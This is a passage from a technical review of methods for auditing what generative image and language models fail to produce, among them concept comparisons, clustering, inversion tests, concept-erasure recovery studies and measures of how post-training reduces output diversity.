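Concepts that were rare in the real images tended to have the largest gaps, especially among suppressed concepts. But the cutoff of 0.1 is a poor way to find rare content, because a concept scores that low only if its average activation falls by ln 9, or about 2.2. Suppose a concept has an activation of 20 in 1% of real images and zero in the rest. Its average is 0.2, so if a model never produced it, its score would be 0.45, which looks almost normal. Counting the images in which each concept is active would reveal the loss.

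Bohacek and colleagues also compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version trained further on people's preferences between images. The tuned version's pictures typically had concept activations closer to those of their real counterparts. This is compatible with the view of Teotia and colleagues that preference training reduces variety, because a model could produce a faithful picture for each caption and still produce nearly the same picture every time it was given that caption. Some of the pictures closest to their counterparts also appeared to reproduce memorised templates.

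### Clustering the two sets

Clustering finds groups of similar items without a fixed list of concepts. Zhang, Jalali and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Differences in Generative Models*, look for clusters that make up a larger share of one set than of the other. Their method, FINC, scores the similarity of any two embeddings from 0 to 1 and summarises each set's similarities in a matrix. If the clusters are well separated, the matrix's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the set lies along each of its main directions, are close to the clusters' shares. Subtracting a multiple ρ of the generated set's matrix from the real set's matrix therefore leaves about

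*p* − ρ*q*

for a cluster with share *p* of the real images and *q* of the generated ones. If zebras make up 2% of the real images and 0.5% of the generated ones, the result is 1.5 points with ρ = 1 and −0.5 points with ρ = 5. Positive results pick out the clusters that are more than ρ times as common in the real images.

FINC ranks clusters by this difference, which favours common content. A kind of image that makes up 0.1% of the real set and is missing from the outputs would score only 0.1 points, far below the zebras the model still produces. Raising ρ helps because it lowers the scores of clusters the model still produces without changing the scores of missing ones.

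FINC's main advance over earlier methods is speed. With 25,000 images in each set, it took about five minutes on an ordinary processor, while an earlier method based on the same idea took about four hours. FINC approximates the similarities with 2,000 random features, so its running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of images.

To test FINC, Zhang and colleagues compared grey handwritten digits with a set in which half the digits were coloured, with a different colour for each digit from 0 to 9. FINC's top ten clusters were the ten coloured digits. They then compared 30,000 real images from a captioned collection with the output of GigaGAN, a text-to-image GAN, and concluded that the model may be weaker at generating zebras, giraffes and trains.

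The zebra result probably arises because GigaGAN draws zebras whose embeddings differ from those of real ones, not because it leaves zebras out. In a separate test on captions from the same collection, zebra pictures had some of the highest automatic scores for matching their captions. FINC can't distinguish missing zebras from odd-looking ones, so the auditor has to look at the pictures. When Zhang and colleagues tried two other embedding networks on GigaGAN, the top two clusters of over-produced images stayed the same but the third changed.

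Comparing only the outputs can also hide which prompts cause a difference. *PromptSplit* (Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia, 2026) multiplies the similarity of two outputs by the similarity of their prompts, so a cluster contains similar answers to similar requests. In a test with 20 prompts for coloured or grey digits, one of the two sources produced the wrong kind of picture for ten prompts, and the method ranked those ten highest.

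The method also works on text. Lotfian and colleagues put 20,000 factual questions to two language models, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. One cluster consisted of questions about who played a role in a film or television series. In the four examples they print, Qwen answered "Morgan Freeman" every time, while Gemma gave four different names. All eight answers were wrong. An accuracy test would have scored the two models equally on these questions and would not have shown that Qwen kept naming the same actor.

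### Asking a model to describe the difference

Clusters still need names, and *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) introduced VisDiff, which automates the naming. A language model reads captions of images from two sets and proposes differences, such as "more people on beaches". CLIP, a network that scores how well a phrase fits an image, then ranks the proposals by how well they separate the sets. The paper warns that VisDiff is far from certain to find every meaningful difference and that a person should interpret the results.

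Captions leave out fine detail, so Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, show a vision-language model the images themselves, with one generator's in the top row and the other's in the bottom row. They then use CLIP to check each proposed difference across the full set of prompts. To test the method against known answers, they made 60 pairs of image sets by adding a detail to the prompts for one set, such as neon colours in peaceful scenes. On a scale where 1 is a match and 0.5 is a related answer, the method's top suggestions averaged 0.60, compared with 0.47 for VisDiff. In one pair, where the added detail was venetian blinds, their method returned "striped window blinds" and VisDiff returned "wooden floor".

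The method found an omission when it was used to compare two real generators, PixArt and SDXL-Lightning. For prompts such as a flower garden around an abandoned gas station, PixArt's images showed the decay and SDXL-Lightning's mostly did not. The method could find this only because PixArt's images included the decay, so an auditor looking for absences should use real images as one of the sets being compared.

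A rare difference is harder to find, since a small random batch of captions may not include it. *LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of sets of real photographs. Both sets in a pair might show dogs in many settings, with surfboards appearing only in the first set and motorcycles only in the second. The distinguishing images make up about 5% of each set. *LatentDiff* runs a sparse autoencoder on both sets and ranks the concepts by how much their activations differ. A ranking can put a small difference first if everything else matches, which a fixed cutoff can't do. Each answer is then scored by how close it is in meaning to the correct word. Over 90 pairs, the average similarity was 0.548, compared with 0.298 for VisDiff. A related word, such as "ocean" for "surfboard", also earns credit, so these figures are not success rates.

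An autoencoder can only detect differences in the concepts it has learned. Flora and colleagues therefore add a second search, in which they train a small classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. A vision-language model captions the images, usually fewer than ten, that the classifier scores as most typical of one set, and a language model summarises the captions. This can reveal content that isn't on the autoencoder's list. But the classifier uses the same embeddings as the autoencoder, so both searches will miss any detail the embeddings don't capture, such as small figures in front of a distant church.

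### Differences between texts

Texts can differ in plot, tone, subject and wording all at once, and *Beyond One Output* (2026) notes there are no agreed units for measuring this variation. One participant in that study found that a model's stories about a boy and his pet could have many different plots, but the boy was always named Joe and the dog was always named Fido. Comparing only the plots would have shown plenty of variety and missed the repeated names.

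A difference that reliably separates two sets of texts can be trivial. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a concept that predicted whether a text came from a person or an AI but responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compare a model with a changed version of itself. They sort prompts into groups by subject and get answers from both versions. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes one difference. Another language model then reads answers to new prompts, without knowing which version wrote them, and scores how well each answer fits the description. They keep the proposed difference only if the scores separate the versions better than chance.

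As a check, Pope and colleagues secretly instructed one copy of a model to adopt a persona, using 36 personas and four runs for each. Every run produced at least one surviving description that matched the persona. This standard is lenient because each run had 35 groups of prompts in which to succeed, but on average 65% of the groups produced a match. When they compared a Llama model with a version trained on another model's reasoning, about 108 of 135 proposed differences survived the test. For a much narrower edit to the model's knowledge, only about 41 of 135 did. Without the test, an auditor would have reported the other 94 or so without good evidence.

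The method is much less likely to find a rare omission. Suppose the original model mentions a subject in 2% of its answers and the new version never does. There is a 67% chance that none of the 20 answers from the original mentions it (0.98<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.67), in which case the language model has nothing to notice. Even if it proposed the right difference, the test would struggle to confirm it. The test's measure of separation is the AUC, the chance that an answer from one version fits the description better than an answer from the other, with ties counting as half. For something that an answer either mentions or doesn't,

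AUC = ½ + ½(*p* − *q*),

where *p* and *q* are the shares of answers that mention it. Here the AUC would be 0.51. In the Llama comparison on the 135 groups, the weakest difference to survive had an AUC of about 0.59, which corresponds to a gap of nearly 20 percentage points. Prompts on subjects close to the missing one would raise *p*, but the auditor would need some idea of where to look.

### False alarms from thousands of comparisons

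If an auditor tests 32,000 concepts at the usual 5% level, a perfect model will appear to differ from the real data on about 1,600 of them. Bohacek and colleagues use cutoffs based on the size of a difference, which don't control this error. An auditor can check for it by splitting the real images into two halves and comparing them in the same way. Any concept that seems suppressed in one half is a false alarm, and the number of these shows how many to expect in the audit.

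Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences to 5%. The procedure sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares the *i*-th with 0.05 × *i*/*m*, and reports every difference up to the last one that falls below its limit. With 32,000 concepts, a difference would need a *p*-value below 0.0000016 to be reported on its own.

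This correction makes rare absences hard to confirm. Suppose a concept appears in 10 of 10,000 real images and in none of the 10,000 generated ones. If the model produced it at the same rate as the real data, each of the 10 sightings would be equally likely to fall in either set, so the chance that all 10 would fall in the real set is (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.001. The procedure would report the concept only if at least 625 concepts were significant in total. With 20 sightings the chance is about one in a million, which is low enough for the procedure to report the concept even if no other concept were significant. An auditor with only 10 sightings can treat the concept as a lead, generate a new set of images and test only that concept, which needs no correction for the other 31,999.

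Xu and colleagues argue that every generative model of complex data is wrong somewhere, so with enough data a test will always find a difference. A significant result therefore shows that a gap exists but not that it matters, so the auditor also needs to report the size of the gap.

### When the prompt is at fault

Captions mention only part of what an image shows. If a caption describes a church but not the fence in front of it, leaving the fence out of the generated picture is not a mistake. Bohacek and colleagues attribute some of their largest mismatches between single images to vague or inaccurate captions.

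Vague captions are a weaker explanation for an absence across a whole set of pictures than for one in a single picture. If 10% of the real images contain a fence, a model that had learned the data faithfully would draw fences in about 10% of its pictures, including some whose captions don't mention one. If fences appear less often than that across thousands of pictures, the model is under-producing them relative to the real images, even if few of the captions mention fences.

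This reasoning holds only if the prompts match the real images. An auditor who writes prompts mostly about cities and compares the results with a general collection of photographs will find villages missing because of the prompts. Lotfian and colleagues' method likewise requires both sets to have the same mix of prompts.

Once a comparison has produced a name for the missing content, such as "bird feeders", the auditor can put that name in a prompt to see whether the model draws the content when asked. Teotia and colleagues did this with glass tables.

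## Inversion tests that ask a model to reconstruct a real example

In inversion, an auditor takes a real photograph, such as one of a bird feeder in a garden, and searches for the input that makes the model reproduce it as closely as possible. If the closest match shows the garden without the feeder, the model may be unable to draw feeders. Inversion doesn't rely on words to describe the feeder, so it can also test the many generators that take no prompt.

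A GAN's generator turns a list of random numbers *z* into an image *G*(*z*). To invert a photograph *x*, a program starts from some *z* and calculates how a small change to each number would affect the difference between *G*(*z*) and *x*. It adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference, then repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network (II)* (2018) proposed using this search to assess and compare GANs. It recommended the search over training a second network to guess the input, because that network may overfit.

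### Counting objects first

Bau and colleagues, who found that the church model leaves out people, ran a simpler test before using inversion. They used a segmentation network to label every pixel of 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images with one of 336 classes, such as bed or curtain, and compared the average area of each class in the two sets. They summarised the differences with the Fréchet Segmentation Distance (FSD), which applies the FID formula to these areas instead of to embeddings.

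| Images compared with real bedrooms | FSD |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| Another sample of real bedrooms | 5.57 |

The last row shows the distance produced by chance alone. Even StyleGAN, the best of the three GANs, scored about four times that. The areas for each class show what is missing, which FSD doesn't. WGAN-GP produced too little bed, curtain and cushion area. StyleGAN got those about right but produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

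Counting can't distinguish a missing object from a badly drawn one. If a model drew people so poorly that the segmentation network failed to recognise them, they would count as missing. Inversion helps because it shows what the model draws in the person's place.

### Inverting only the later layers

Searching directly for *z* in Progressive GAN, which has 15 layers, ended far from the target even when the target was one of the model's own images, for which a perfect *z* certainly existed. Training a second network to predict *z* worked only slightly better.

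Bau and colleagues therefore split the generator in two. The early layers turn *z* into an intermediate state *r*, and the later layers, *F*, turn *r* into the image. Every image the whole model can make comes from some *r*, so if no *r* makes *F* produce a photograph, no *z* makes the whole model produce it. But *F* may produce a photograph that the whole model can't, because an auditor can feed *F* states that the early layers never produce.

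Their search has three steps:

1. Train a network, one layer at a time, to work backwards from generated images to *z*.
2. Use it to guess *z* for the photograph, and run the early layers on that guess to get a starting *r*.
3. Adjust *r* until *F*(*r*) matches the photograph as closely as possible, with a penalty for moving far from what the early layers would produce.

As a control, Bau and colleagues inverted 100 of the model's own images and recovered them almost perfectly, with a correlation above 99%. They then inverted real photographs containing people and other under-represented objects. Large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence disappeared from the reconstructions, leaving scenes that looked as if they had never been there. They show similar examples for vehicles, signs and monuments. The low counts of people were therefore probably not caused by the model drawing people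 too badly to recognise.

The reconstructions also show what replaces unfamiliar content. Given a photograph of a dining table with a white tablecloth, the bedroom model produced something like a bed with a white sheet. The church model lost some architectural styles even where it kept the building's overall shape. Rarity can't fully explain such losses, because the church model neglected people even though they were more common in its training photographs than some other classes, such as fountains.

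The argument about *F* is sound, but it requires a search over every possible *r*, and the penalty in the third step keeps the search close to its starting guess. This matters little for the model's own images, where the starting guess had a 95.5% correlation with the true *r*. For a photograph unlike anything the model generates, the starting guess may be much further off, and the penalty could prevent the search from reaching an *r* that works.

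The control also may not show that the search can recover people. If the model drew a large figure once in 10,000 images, a sample of 100 would have a 99% chance of containing none. The control would be more convincing if it included the most unusual images the model had generated. The object counts are still good evidence of under-production because they don't depend on any search.

### When the search is at fault

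An inversion search can fail to find an input even when one exists. In *Image2StyleGAN* (2019), Abdal, Qin and Wonka inverted photographs with a StyleGAN trained on faces, then inverted the reconstruction, and repeated this seven times. After the first round, every target was an image the model had just made, yet each new reconstruction lost more detail.

Framing can also cause failures. When Abdal and colleagues moved one face 140 pixels to the right, the reconstruction error was 0.78 on their scale, compared with averages of 0.31 for ordinary face photographs and 0.75 for cats. An auditor who saw only the error might conclude that the model could not generate that person's face, when the problem was the face's position in the image.

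The starting point also matters. Faces came out better when the search began from the model's average face, while dogs and cars came out better from random starts. Running several searches for each photograph reduces the risk of getting stuck. Suppose a single search succeeds on 60% of the model's own images and different starts fail independently. Five starts would then all fail only about 1% of the time (0.4<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.01). If all five failed on most photographs with people, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, though the photographs might still be harder to search for than the model's own images.

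Even a thorough search can mislead an auditor who looks for an exact copy. Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, started each search from the closest of about 500 generated images and repeated the process about four times. They could usually recover the GANs' own images, but errors for training photographs were about ten times as large. Reconstructions of bird photographs showed realistic but different birds, so the model had clearly not dropped birds, even though it couldn't reproduce those particular photographs.

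Total reconstruction error is also a poor guide to what a model has learned. Friedman and Weiss found that a StyleGAN trained only on herons reconstructed plain blocks of colour and some photographs of house numbers better than it reconstructed herons. Many images of sports cars had about the same error as the herons, because the model reproduced the background and left out the car.

The auditor should therefore check whether each kind of object in a photograph also appears in its reconstruction, instead of how closely the whole image matches. A segmentation network can measure the area each kind of object covers in the photographs and in the reconstructions. Suppose the reconstructions of church photographs keep 90% of the area of doors and 85% of trees but only 5% of people. A search that was weak overall would not easily explain this difference, particularly if the people and the doors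 were about the same size.

### When a success proves too little

A reconstruction can succeed by using internal states that the model never reaches in ordinary use. In *Exploiting GAN Internal Capacity for High-Quality Reconstruction of Natural Images*, Pividori, Grinblat and Uzal (2019) inverted 1,000 generated and 1,000 real images with BigGAN, a GAN trained on a large collection of everyday photographs. Searching for the input vector *z* recovered the generated images almost perfectly, but gave only loosely related pictures for the real ones. Searching over the output of the first layer instead also gave high-quality reconstructions of the real images.

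BigGAN's first layer turns *z* into a list ten to a hundred times as long. Because this layer only multiplies and adds, it can output only a thin slice of the possible lists of that length. For example, if it turned a single number *z* into the pair (*z*, 2*z*), it could output (1, 2) but never (1, 0), although the later layers would accept either. The search over the first layer's output can try lists that the layer can't output, so it can find images that no *z* produces.

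Moving gradually from one reconstructed photograph to another of the same class gave a series of plausible images, so the new states were not arbitrary. Pividori and colleagues conclude that in many cases of apparent mode dropping, the later layers can produce the content but the input never triggers it.

This complicates the result for churches. Bau and colleagues penalised departures from what the early layers would produce, and a weaker penalty might have brought some of the missing people back. That would not make them any more common in the model's output, but it would change the diagnosis. Inverting at both levels can help to locate the problem:

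| Search over *z* | Search over an inner layer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The model can produce the image, though perhaps only from an unusual input |
| Fails | Succeeds | The later layers can draw it, but the early layers may never produce the state it needs |
| Fails | Fails | The model probably can't draw it, if the search passes its controls |

A successful reconstruction is weaker evidence that a model represents an example when the search has more freedom. Each of StyleGAN's 18 layers normally receives the same list of 512 numbers. Abdal and colleagues couldn't invert photographs well under this restriction, so they gave each layer its own list, for a total of 9,216 numbers. A StyleGAN trained on faces could then reproduce cats, dogs, paintings and cars.

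The recovered inputs show how artificial the reconstructions of non-face images were. Their average distance from the input for an average face was about 31 for faces, 71 for cats, 83 for cars and 104 for paintings. Blending the inputs for two different faces gave a convincing third face, but blends between images of different kinds showed the outlines of human faces. Abdal and colleagues suspect that the early layers still form a face and the later ones cover it. *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models* (2019) likewise got GANs to produce images outside their training domain, and keeping the inputs close to the usual ones gave no significant advantage.

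### Possible, probable and frequent

A generator could take one number from the standard normal distribution and draw a bird feeder only if that number is above 6. A search would quickly find a suitable input and could reproduce a photograph of a feeder perfectly. In ordinary use, however, the number would exceed 6 about once in a billion draws. Reconstruction shows only that the generator can produce an image. How often it produces similar images depends on the total probability of the inputs that yield them.

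An auditor can often detect such unusual inputs. The length of a list of 512 standard normal numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares) is usually close to √512 ≈ 22.6, and is between 21 and 24 about 96% of the time. Ordinary sampling would essentially never produce an input of length 40, so a search that returns one has found an abnormal input. An input of the right length can still be abnormal, such as when all its numbers are equal. A set of inputs can also be abnormal as a whole even when each one looks normal. According to *Generator Reversal* (2017), the inputs recovered for real data can follow a very different distribution from the simple one the GAN assumes.

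Likelihood, the usual measure of how probable a model makes an image, does not show how often the model produces that kind of image. The probability a model assigns to a short text answer is also how often it gives that answer. For an image, likelihood is a density, or probability per unit of volume in the space of possible images. The frequency of a kind of image is its density multiplied by the volume it occupies. If plain blocks of colour have 1,000 times the density of herons but occupy a billionth of the volume, they will appear a millionth as often.

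Friedman and Weiss estimated likelihoods by assuming a little random noise on top of each GAN's output, so that photographs close to what the model can make also received a likelihood. The heron model gave house numbers a higher likelihood than real herons. To test whether training photographs are typical of each model, they calculated the average log-likelihood of generated images and the range that would contain the averages for 95% of sets of 50 generated images. For every GAN they studied, the average for training photographs was outside this range, although these GANs had good FID scores.

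### Controls for an inversion test

These results suggest five controls:

| Control | Mistake it helps to avoid |
|---|---|
| Invert the model's own images, including unusual ones | Trusting a search that can't find inputs known to exist |
| Start from several points | Treating a stuck search as an omission |
| Invert real photographs without the suspect content, some of them held out of training | Treating a general difficulty with real photographs as an omission |
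| Match the photographs for framing, sharpness and amount of detail | Blaming the content for a difference in image quality |
| Compare the recovered inputs with normal ones | Counting images that ordinary sampling would never produce |

If a model reconstructs its training photographs well but similar ones held out of training badly, it may have memorised the training photographs instead of learning to represent that kind of image in general. Bau and colleagues inverted both groups, along with photographs of unrelated scenes, but they show examples without giving error rates for each group.

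### Running a diffusion model backwards

Diffusion models need a different kind of inversion. An ordinary sampler may add fresh randomness at each step, but a deterministic one does not, so each starting noise leads to exactly one image. Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024), in *There and Back Again*, study the standard way of reversing this process, called DDIM inversion. Let *x*<sub>0</sub> be the image and *x*<sub>*T*</sub> the starting noise. Each backward step has the form

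*x*<sub>*t*</sub> = *a*<sub>*t*</sub>*x*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *b*<sub>*t*</sub>ε(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>),

where *a*<sub>*t*</sub> and *b*<sub>*t*</sub> are fixed numbers and ε is the network's estimate of the noise. The unknown *x*<sub>*t*</sub> appears on both sides, so the method uses ε(*x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>) as an approximation. The error is small if *x*<sub>*t*</sub> and *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub> are close, which usually means taking many small steps.

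If computed exactly, this process could start from any image and return to it. A photograph of a bird feeder would have its own starting noise even if the model had never learned about feeders, and so would television static. A GAN's short input limits which images it can make, whereas a diffusion model's noise has as many numbers as the image it works on. Near-perfect reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence of what the model generates.

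A poor reconstruction isn't clear evidence of an omission either. *Instability in Diffusion ODEs* (2025) shows that the reconstruction process can greatly amplify small numerical errors, and finds that reconstruction error in Stable Diffusion 3.5 rises with this instability. Many diffusion models also work on a compressed version of the image, so detail can be lost before inversion starts.

Diffusion models, like GANs, reconstruct their own images more accurately than real ones. *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2023) reported this difference and used it to detect generated images. An auditor who compared bird feeder photographs only with the model's own images would probably find that the model reconstructed the photographs less accurately, whatever they showed. Comparing them with other real photographs avoids this problem.

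### What the recovered noise reveals

Checking whether the recovered noise is normal can be more informative than checking the reconstruction. Stable Diffusion 1.4 starts from 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 random numbers. The negative log-likelihood of genuine noise averages

½ × 16,384 × (ln 2π + 1) ≈ 23,248,

with a standard deviation of about 91. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, inverted a church photograph and a version of it cut into small squares and shuffled. The original's noise scored about 23,050, roughly two standard deviations below the average, while the shuffled version's scored about 23,890, seven above it. The shuffled image also came back much less accurately. The check can therefore expose a very strange image, but an ordinary photograph of something the model never draws is much less strange than a shuffled one.

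Normal noise scores close to 23,248, so an auditor should be suspicious of scores far above or below that. Noise made entirely of zeros has the highest possible likelihood and would score about 15,056, but ordinary sampling never produces anything like it, and it gave a poor image in tests by Rusanovsky and colleagues.

The auditor should compare noise recovered from real photographs with noise recovered from the model's own images, not with fresh noise, because inversion itself distorts what it recovers. Staniszewski and colleagues generated images from known noise, inverted them, and averaged the strongest correlations between pixels within small patches of the noise. For SDXL, the average rose from 0.036 in the original noise to 0.155 in the recovered noise, and for another model, DeepFloyd IF, it rose from 0.039 to 0.498. In the recovered noise, smooth areas of the image such as sky had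 the least variation, and outlines of the original objects were sometimes visible.

Image quality can also affect the result. *Accelerating Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems through Shortcut Sampling* (2023) found that the more resolution an image had lost, the further its recovered noise departed from the normal distribution. If the only photographs of a village festival are small and blurred, the noise recovered from them may look abnormal even if the model can draw the festival.

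### Why likelihood favours blurry pictures

A deterministic diffusion model also gives a likelihood for any image, as *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) showed. The calculation follows the image to its noise and keeps track of how much the path stretches or squeezes the space around it:

log *p*(image) = log *p*(noise) + total log stretching from image to noise.

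If the path from image to noise expands a small neighbourhood of the image to 100 times its volume, the image's density is 100 times the density at the noise it maps to. Two images can therefore map to equally normal noise and have very different likelihoods.

A model can assign an image a high likelihood without producing it often. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) introduced a sampler that targets high-likelihood images. It produced cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures with far higher likelihoods than ordinary samples, although the training data contained no cartoons and ordinary sampling never returned such images in practice. On one set of face photographs, likelihood estimates had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image, and blurring an image raised its likelihood.

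The problem also affects other models. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) reports that a different type of generator, which calculates exact likelihoods, gave very high scores to sketches and other images poorly represented in its training data.

Comparing a model's likelihoods for church photographs with and without people could easily mislead an auditor, because people add detail, which lowers the likelihood even if the model draws them as often as it should. Comparing people with equally detailed objects, such as parked bicycles, would reduce this problem, but the auditor would still have to generate images and count how often each appears.

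### Concepts that developers tried to erase

Developers sometimes edit an image model to stop it from producing a concept, such as nudity or a copyrighted character. These models are useful test cases because they certainly represented the concept before the edit. Several studies since 2024 have found that a concept can still be recovered after it stops appearing in ordinary outputs.

Rusanovsky and colleagues tested nine erasure methods on six concepts. The edited models could still reconstruct pictures of the erased concepts, starting from noise about as probable as the noise recovered for ordinary photographs. They could also reconstruct the same picture from several very different starting points. The researchers conclude that the models had not truly forgotten the concepts.

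That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, since a diffusion model can in principle reconstruct any image. Rusanovsky and colleagues compared the edited models with the original and found that many edits had little effect on their measure. But they did not include a model that had never learned the concept. If such a model reconstructed churches equally well, the test could not show whether an edited model still represents them.

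*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes avoidance, where an edit steers the model away from a concept it can still generate, from removal, where the edit makes the concept itself improbable. The paper applies several kinds of test to seven erasure methods. Some methods looked thorough in one test but failed another, so passing a single test is weak evidence of removal. Thorough removal also made models worse at generating unrelated concepts. A classifier recognised these concepts in 52–53% of images from the two models that resisted recovery best overall, compared with 70–75% for the four least resistant.

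Some of these tests gave the model part of a picture of the concept, or an unfinished image from the original model. Lu and colleagues treat a recovered concept as a sign that the model retains knowledge of it, but some of the information could have come from the images supplied in the test.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested six erasure methods on 13 concepts, using information from the original model to help recover what had been erased. Recovery was common for everyday objects and nudity but limited for most artistic styles and copyrighted characters. Random interventions of the same size rarely recovered a concept, so disturbing the model was not enough by itself. The researchers acknowledge, however, that an edited model might build the concept from the information supplied rather than from anything it had kept. Some apparent recoveries contained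 only textures or parts of the object.

Newer edits may be harder to undo. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) argues that earlier methods tie a concept too closely to a single keyword, and reports that erasing a more varied description makes the concept much harder to recover. Another recovery method might still succeed where those in the study failed, just as a GAN might be able to draw a bird feeder even if a search doesn't find one.

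## What post-training removes from a language model's outputs

The erasure studies compared an edited image model with the original. Most chatbots also have an original, the base model, which learned only to continue text before post-training. An auditor who can run both models can use the base model's output distribution as the reference and needs no outside data.

### Comparing a model with its base

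The auditor gives the base model and the post-trained model the same prompts, draws many samples from each under the same settings, and sorts the answers into distinct kinds. Kinds that only the base model produced may have been lost in post-training. A base model may continue a question with more questions, so the auditor usually has to add something like "Answer:" to the prompt. If the post-trained model gets a different format, part of the difference in answers may come from the format.

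Some kinds of answer will seem to vanish by chance. If an answer has a probability of one in 1,000 in both the base and post-trained models, a sample of 1,000 will miss it 37% of the time. To check for such false alarms, auditors can compare two separate samples from the base model, as in the split-half check for image sets.

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version can't reveal content that the base model already lacked. Companies that offer a model only as a service tend to keep the base version private, so most of the evidence comes from open models.

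### Why rewards narrow a model's answers

Preference training gives each answer *y* a reward *R*(*y*), which estimates how much people would like it. The usual objective is to maximise the average of

*R*(*y*) − β ln[*p*(*y*) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*)]

over the new model's answers, where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the original distribution and *p* the new one. The second term penalises moving away from the original, and β sets how strongly. The best possible distribution is

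*p*<sub>1</sub>(*y*) = *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange this formula to get *R*(*y*) = β ln[*p*<sub>1</sub>(*y*)/*p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*)] + β ln *Z*, and substitute it into the objective. What remains is β ln *Z* minus β times the average of ln[*p*(*y*)/*p*<sub>1</sub>(*y*)]. That average is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when *p* equals *p*<sub>1</sub>.

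Suppose a base model names one of three festivals, and β is 0.2.

| Answer | Before | Reward | exp(reward/β) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glastonbury | 60% | 1.0 | 148.4 | 83.9% |
| Rio Carnival | 30% | 0.8 | 54.6 | 15.4% |
| Eisteddfod | 10% | 0.4 | 7.4 | 0.7% |

The Eisteddfod's probability falls from 10% to 0.7% even though its reward is positive, because the other two have higher rewards. A sample of 100 answers would now miss it about half the time.

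A finite reward never multiplies a probability by exactly zero, so this loss is practical rather than structural. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every answer keeps some probability and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. But the proof only rules out a probability of exactly zero, and an answer's probability could still fall to 10<sup>−20</sup>. Truncation can then reduce a small probability to zero. If each festival's name starts with a different token, top-*p* sampling with *p* = 0.95 keeps all three before training but drops the Eisteddfod afterwards.

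Rewards can favour common answers even when rare ones are just as good. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompts, with both answers in each pair rated equally correct. Raters still tended to give a higher overall rating to the answer that was more probable under a base model. If the reward includes α times the logarithm of the original probability, the formula raises that probability to the power γ = 1 + α/β. With α twice as large as β, γ is 3, and the probabilities of three equally good festivals would change from 60%, 30% and 10% to 88.5%, 11.1% and 0.4%.

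The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model, both clearly above zero. They use the log-likelihood per token, whereas the formula requires the log-likelihood of the whole answer. The estimates are good evidence that the bias exists, but they don't show how much narrowing it causes.

### Where one family of models lost its variety

The developers of Olmo 3, an open family of models, released the versions from every stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 of the 7-billion-parameter versions on 15 tasks. They drew 16 answers per prompt and measured variety as the average distance between the answers' embeddings.

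Two lines of models, Think and Instruct, went through three stages: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers; and reinforcement learning, which rewards its own successful attempts. A third line, RL-Zero, had only reinforcement learning. The table gives each change in variety as a percentage of the base model's variety.

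| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the lost variety was therefore due to imitation rather than preference training, particularly in Think, whose examples came from only two other models. Instruct was fine-tuned from the already narrowed Think model on a broader mix of sources, and it recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. This fits the explanation that training on narrow examples narrows a model's answers, but the two lines also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the examples.

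Whether an audit finds a loss of variety depends on the measure. On creative writing, a score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An auditor who measured only wording would have reported an improvement. Judges preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though the trained models' stories were less varied in meaning.

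Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't fix the loss of variety on their own. They tested only one such change, making the Think models answer without first writing out their reasoning. It lowered accuracy and restored almost no variety. They did not try asking for several different answers, which works better.

### How often finished chatbots repeat themselves

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and report detailed results for 25 of the models. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical embeddings. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

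Random pairs are a weak baseline because answers to different requests share neither topic nor format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The original study's same-request pairs exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

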